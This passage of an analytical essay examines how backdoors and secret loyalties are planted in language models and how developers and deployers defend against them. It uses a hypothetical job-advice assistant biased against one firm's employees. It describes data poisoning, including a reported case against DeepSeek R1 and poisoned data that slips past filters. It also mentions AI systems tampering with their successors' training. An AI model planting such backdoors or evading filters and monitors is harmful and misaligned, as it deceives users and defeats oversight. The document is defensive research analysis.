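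Lastly, a backdoor that repeatedly harms people leaves evidence. If it targets one user in a million, a service with 100 million users would have about 100 targets. If each target asks ten relevant questions a year and the backdoor fires 70% of the time, it produces about 700 bad answers a year. Similarly, some drug side effects appear only after the drug goes on sale, when far more people take it than took part in the trials. Norvale's employees might also compare their advice with what friends at other firms received.

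This evidence is more useful for some payloads than for others. The target will probably notice a bank transfer she didn't request, but only after the money has gone. If a backdoor raised the rate of bad advice from 5% to 9%, no single employee would have much reason to complain. The thousand relevant conversations in a year would be enough to detect the difference, but only if someone compared Norvale's employees with everyone else.

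## What can developers and deployers do when tests cannot settle the matter?

The owner of the Norvale assistant can't test every kind of user, and waiting for complaints means some employees get bad advice first. But some precautions work even if nobody identifies the trigger. Some make a backdoor harder to plant, some keep the trigger from reaching the model, and some limit the damage when the backdoor fires.

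### Who might tamper with a model?

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think foreign states are the most likely to attack the most advanced American models, followed by insiders at AI companies and by terrorist groups. They expect terrorists to manage only crude attacks. Their list of possible attackers also includes AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors.

Banerjee and Aarne expect most attackers to poison training data. An outsider who publishes a poisoned web page can't be sure it will get past the developer's filters or that its effect will last through later training. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, who can also study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than web text.

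One reported example of data poisoning comes from outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. The researcher did not need access to DeepSeek's systems.

Banerjee and Aarne leave out attackers who only want money, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. That may be true of attacks on the leading models, but Norvale's motive would be financial, and its attack would be much cheaper because it would need only one contractor with access to a small fine-tuning dataset.

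### Signed weights and training records

A digital signature lets a deployer check that nobody has swapped or altered a model's weights. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that changes if even one weight changes. The developer then signs that number with a secret key. The deployer computes the number from its own copy of the weights and compares it with the signed one.

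Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check while the model is in service. A hash doesn't show what changed, as a comparison of weights does, but it doesn't require the deployer to have a second copy of the model. Neither method helps if the publisher's own model already contained the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to prove to users which system prompt a model is running, since an attacker could put the trigger there.

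Verifying the training itself is harder, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed number to compare them with. A developer could save the weights after each step, along with the data used, so that an auditor could repeat part of the training and check the result. For an 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight, each copy takes 16 gigabytes, so saving 100,000 steps would take 1.6 petabytes, not counting the other values an auditor would need. Repeating a training run also doesn't normally give exactly the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne say both problems need more research.

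Keeping records of the training data is more practical. A developer can note where and when it obtained each document, which model wrote any synthetic text, and who changed the dataset. It can keep these records in storage that nobody can overwrite, and require two people to approve each change and release. The rules have to apply to executives too, whom Banerjee and Aarne single out because they can often override security controls and have a plausible reason for unusual access.

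Such records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a Norvale employee complains, the owner can search the fine-tuning data for conversations about the firm and find out who added them. This could settle whether the bad advice was planted or accidental. Tracing a known behaviour to its source is also easier than screening a dataset for anything suspicious, although Banerjee and Aarne still consider such tracing an open problem for large models.

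Banerjee and Aarne present no experiments on how well these controls keep backdoors out. They recommend that the US government test this with mock attacks, starting with one or two AI companies that volunteer. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. They also propose voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest level should stop a team of about ten professionals with a budget of $1 million. The highest should stop a state operation with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion, but it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Their other two recommendations are a centre where developers and security agencies share information about attacks, and new government research programmes.

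### How good would a data filter have to be?

Developers already filter their training data, but a small number of poisoned documents can be enough for a backdoor. If a backdoor needs k poisoned documents and the filter catches a share d of them, the attacker must supply about

N = k / (1 − d).

The gibberish backdoor took 250 poisoned documents (k). If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 (N) for 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only 0.00029% of the text for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The figure is rough because nobody has tested whether 250 documents are enough for a model that large.

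The filter multiplies the attacker's work by 1,000, and a campaign of 250,000 documents is harder to hide than one of 250. But it also discards harmless text. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would throw away a trillion clean tokens along with about 287 million poisoned ones. Anyone searching the discarded text for an attack would find about one poisoned token in every 3,500.

The calculation also assumes that the filter can recognise poison, and some poison is less blatant than the conversations loyal to a politician. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly what to look for. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude, after enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety filter and still made another model misbehave (described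 in Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre*, 2026). In November, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen a backdoor instead of weakening it.

A developer should also check that nobody has tampered with the filter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known poisoned examples in the data from time to time. If the filter usually catches 99 of 100 and one day catches only 80, the developer has a reason to investigate.

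The owner of the Norvale assistant has a much smaller dataset and could have people read all of it. But bad job advice looks ordinary, so counting how often each firm appears might work better than reading. If Norvale appears in 300 of 20,000 conversations and no other firm of its size appears in more than five, someone should investigate why.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

Dave Banerjee, lead author of *AI Integrity*, argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026) that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model acquires without anyone intending it. Even if all five of his reasons are correct, they don't show that defenders have an advantage over attackers, because he only compares the two threats with each other.

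One reason is that a defender can copy the attacker's method, study the traces it leaves and look for them in other models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim and says only that it is possible. Kaneko's proof offers some support when the attacker can only poison data. But the random-features backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who knows how the attacker made it.

Banerjee also expects attackers to use an AI company's own automated researchers to plant a loyalty. The company could then watch for suspicious instructions from its staff to these researchers, which should be easier to understand than the work of a very capable AI. This monitoring wouldn't catch an outsider who poisons public web pages, or a contractor who writes a few hundred bad conversations for the Norvale assistant by hand.

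His most useful point for deployers is that an attacker who has compromised one company probably hasn't compromised its competitors, so models from different developers can be used to check each other. The owner of the Norvale assistant could also send every question about a job offer to a second developer's model. Disagreement between the two wouldn't work as an alarm, because models without backdoors also disagree. If they disagree about 5% of offers, 50,000 conversations would produce about 2,500 disagreements, and perhaps one of them would involve a Norvale employee. But the owner could show every user both answers, which would give the Norvale employee at least one answer unaffected by the backdoor without the owner having to identify that conversation.

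This protection fails if both models learned from the same poisoned web pages. It also costs roughly twice as much to run. Banerjee thinks one AI company will more likely than not pull well ahead of the others, which would leave no equally capable model to check that company's model.

Banerjee's fourth reason is that a company only has to catch each attacker once. It can dismiss the person responsible and train the model again, whereas misalignment may return after retraining. This depends on tracing the loyalty to someone, which is hard without good access records. Banerjee also concedes that foreign states are difficult to keep out permanently.

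The fifth is that few people are plausible principals, although this doesn't narrow down the users a backdoor might target. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also treats the specific principal as a starting point for defenders.

Banerjee doubts that leading AI companies have the monitoring and security that these defences require. His aim is deterrence, which doesn't require perfect detection. An attacker may give up if the attack is difficult and the punishment severe enough.

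### Keeping the user's identity from the model

A backdoor can't respond to information that the model never receives. Suppose a filter r removes the user's employer from each input. If two inputs x and x′ differ only in the employer, the filtered versions are identical, so

p(y | r(x)) = p(y | r(x′)).

The model is then equally likely to give bad advice to both users, whatever someone has planted in its weights. Random testing can't provide this guarantee for a small group.

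The deployer is in the best position to limit what the model learns about the user, because it controls the software that assembles the prompt. The simplest step is to stop adding the user's name, employer and saved notes when the task doesn't need them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend research on a broader version of this idea, giving an AI system only the information essential to its work.

Removing every clue is much harder, because employees can reveal where they work without naming the firm. The filter may need a language model to recognise such clues, and that model should come from a different source. An attacker can also prepare for the filter, as the tests of voice anonymisation showed.

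Withholding a user's identity from an assistant also makes some answers worse. For example, an assistant that doesn't know a user works at Norvale can't warn her that the company has a fixed pay scale and won't negotiate.

A compromise is to give the model a less specific description of the user's employer. The software could replace "Norvale" with "a small engineering firm with a fixed pay scale". A backdoor that needs the firm's name could not fire. An attacker who expected this could use the description as the trigger, but would have to target everyone who fits it. If 200 firms of Norvale's size fit, the backdoor would affect one conversation in 250 instead of one in 50,000. A random test of 1,000 conversations would then have a 98% chance of including at least one affected user. The employee would still lose any advice that depends on facts specific to Norvale.

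### Comparing real users after release

The operator can withhold the user's employer from the model but store it in a separate database. Graders can then judge a sample of answers without seeing where the users work, and an analyst can compare the results by employer. This check uses real conversations, which contain wording, documents and account data that testers find hard to imitate.

The comparison also needs fewer conversations than a matched test, because the operator already knows the rate of bad advice for everyone else very precisely. Suppose that rate is 5% and the operator compares 5,000 employers, correcting for multiple comparisons. The table shows roughly how many Norvale conversations would give an 80% chance of noticing the problem, and how many conversations the service would need to handle in total if one in 50,000 involves a Norvale employee.

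| Bad advice to Norvale employees | Norvale conversations needed | Conversations across the service |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35 | 1.75 million |
| 9% | 900 | 45 million |

To find the larger effect, the operator could grade 35 conversations from each employer, or 175,000 in total. A small service might take years to collect that many conversations. A gap wouldn't prove a backdoor, because Norvale's employees may ask harder questions or get unusual offers. The operator would still need a matched test to rule out these explanations, but would know which employer to test.

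This intrudes on users' privacy, because the operator has to know where each user works and let someone read what the user wrote about their pay. For other identity triggers, the operator would need to record facts such as religion or health, which many users would rather not share and which EU law restricts companies from collecting. The theft of such a database could also harm users.

The usual privacy protections can hide the pattern. If the operator reports only on groups of at least 100 people, it might have to combine 20 Norvale employees with 80 people from other firms. Assuming they all ask equally often, a gap of 30 percentage points would shrink to 6.

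Adding random noise to the results may work better. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard that limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. To meet it at a common setting, the operator would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to a count of bad answers, if each user contributes one conversation. With 35 Norvale conversations, the operator would expect about 2 bad answers from a normal model and 12 from one with the larger effect, so the noise would hardly obscure the difference. But it would hide a backdoor aimed at a single person, because the method is designed to hide what happens to any individual. The noise also protects only the published results, and the operator still has to collect the original data.

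Only the company that runs the service can make this comparison, because a developer that just publishes a model's weights never sees the conversations.

### Limiting what an agent can do

*AI control* means running a model safely even though it may be compromised. Banerjee and Aarne describe several methods, including narrow tasks, isolated environments and continuous monitoring, but they consider AI control the least developed of the approaches they discuss. A company that deploys an agent can apply the simplest method by requiring a person's approval before the agent takes any high-stakes or irreversible action.

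This would have worked well against the speech backdoor that added a bank transfer to Judi Dench's requests. If the software had asked her to confirm each transfer and she had wrongly approved one in 50, the share of her clips that led to a transfer would have fallen from roughly 45–77% to about 0.9–1.5%. The bank wouldn't have needed to know that the speech recogniser had a backdoor, or whose voice triggered it.

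The approval has to bypass the component that may be compromised. If Dench confirmed by voice, the same recogniser would transcribe her answer, and another backdoor in that study could reverse the meaning of a sentence. A button on her phone would be safer.

Approval also works only if the person can recognise a harmful action. An unexpected payment is easier to spot than a subtle flaw in a program. People who see hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them. The Norvale assistant only gives advice, so there is no action to block. The employee makes the final decision herself, based on the answer that the backdoor has corrupted.

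### What developers disclose

Users and deployers who can't inspect a model have to rely on what its developer reports. According to Banerjee and Aarne, OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. These tests can find a slant that appears in everyone's answers, but they would probably miss one that depends on who is asking.

Anthropic's risk reports contain little about backdoors that people plant on purpose. Its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 excludes threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central role. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers them and claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but the argument takes up less than one of its 186 pages.

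*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* summarises Anthropic's argument that an attacker would find it difficult to plant a capable backdoor undetected and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe, but describes this argument as unsatisfying. Banerjee and Aarne also see more motive than Anthropic does, since a foreign state or an ambitious executive could gain a great deal from a model that secretly served them. The August report lists among its limitations that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. But this part of the report concerns catastrophic harm, so it would not cover a backdoor that cost Norvale's employees some of their pay.

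Anthropic also monitors training data. In a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its mock attacks on the monitoring system had tested only one key component. Anthropic's October securities filing says that monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research Meant to Keep*.

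Outside evaluators can check some of these statements, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that they often get little time and limited access to models and information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this exercise, which examined misalignment in agents that the companies use internally.

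METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied only on the internal version of the report. They could therefore judge Anthropic's reasoning but not independently check its evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing.

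Anthropic has since given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, but it can still require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

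Even METR's staff can't see customer data. This protects users' privacy but prevents METR from comparing how Anthropic's models treat different groups of real users. For now, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to make that comparison itself.
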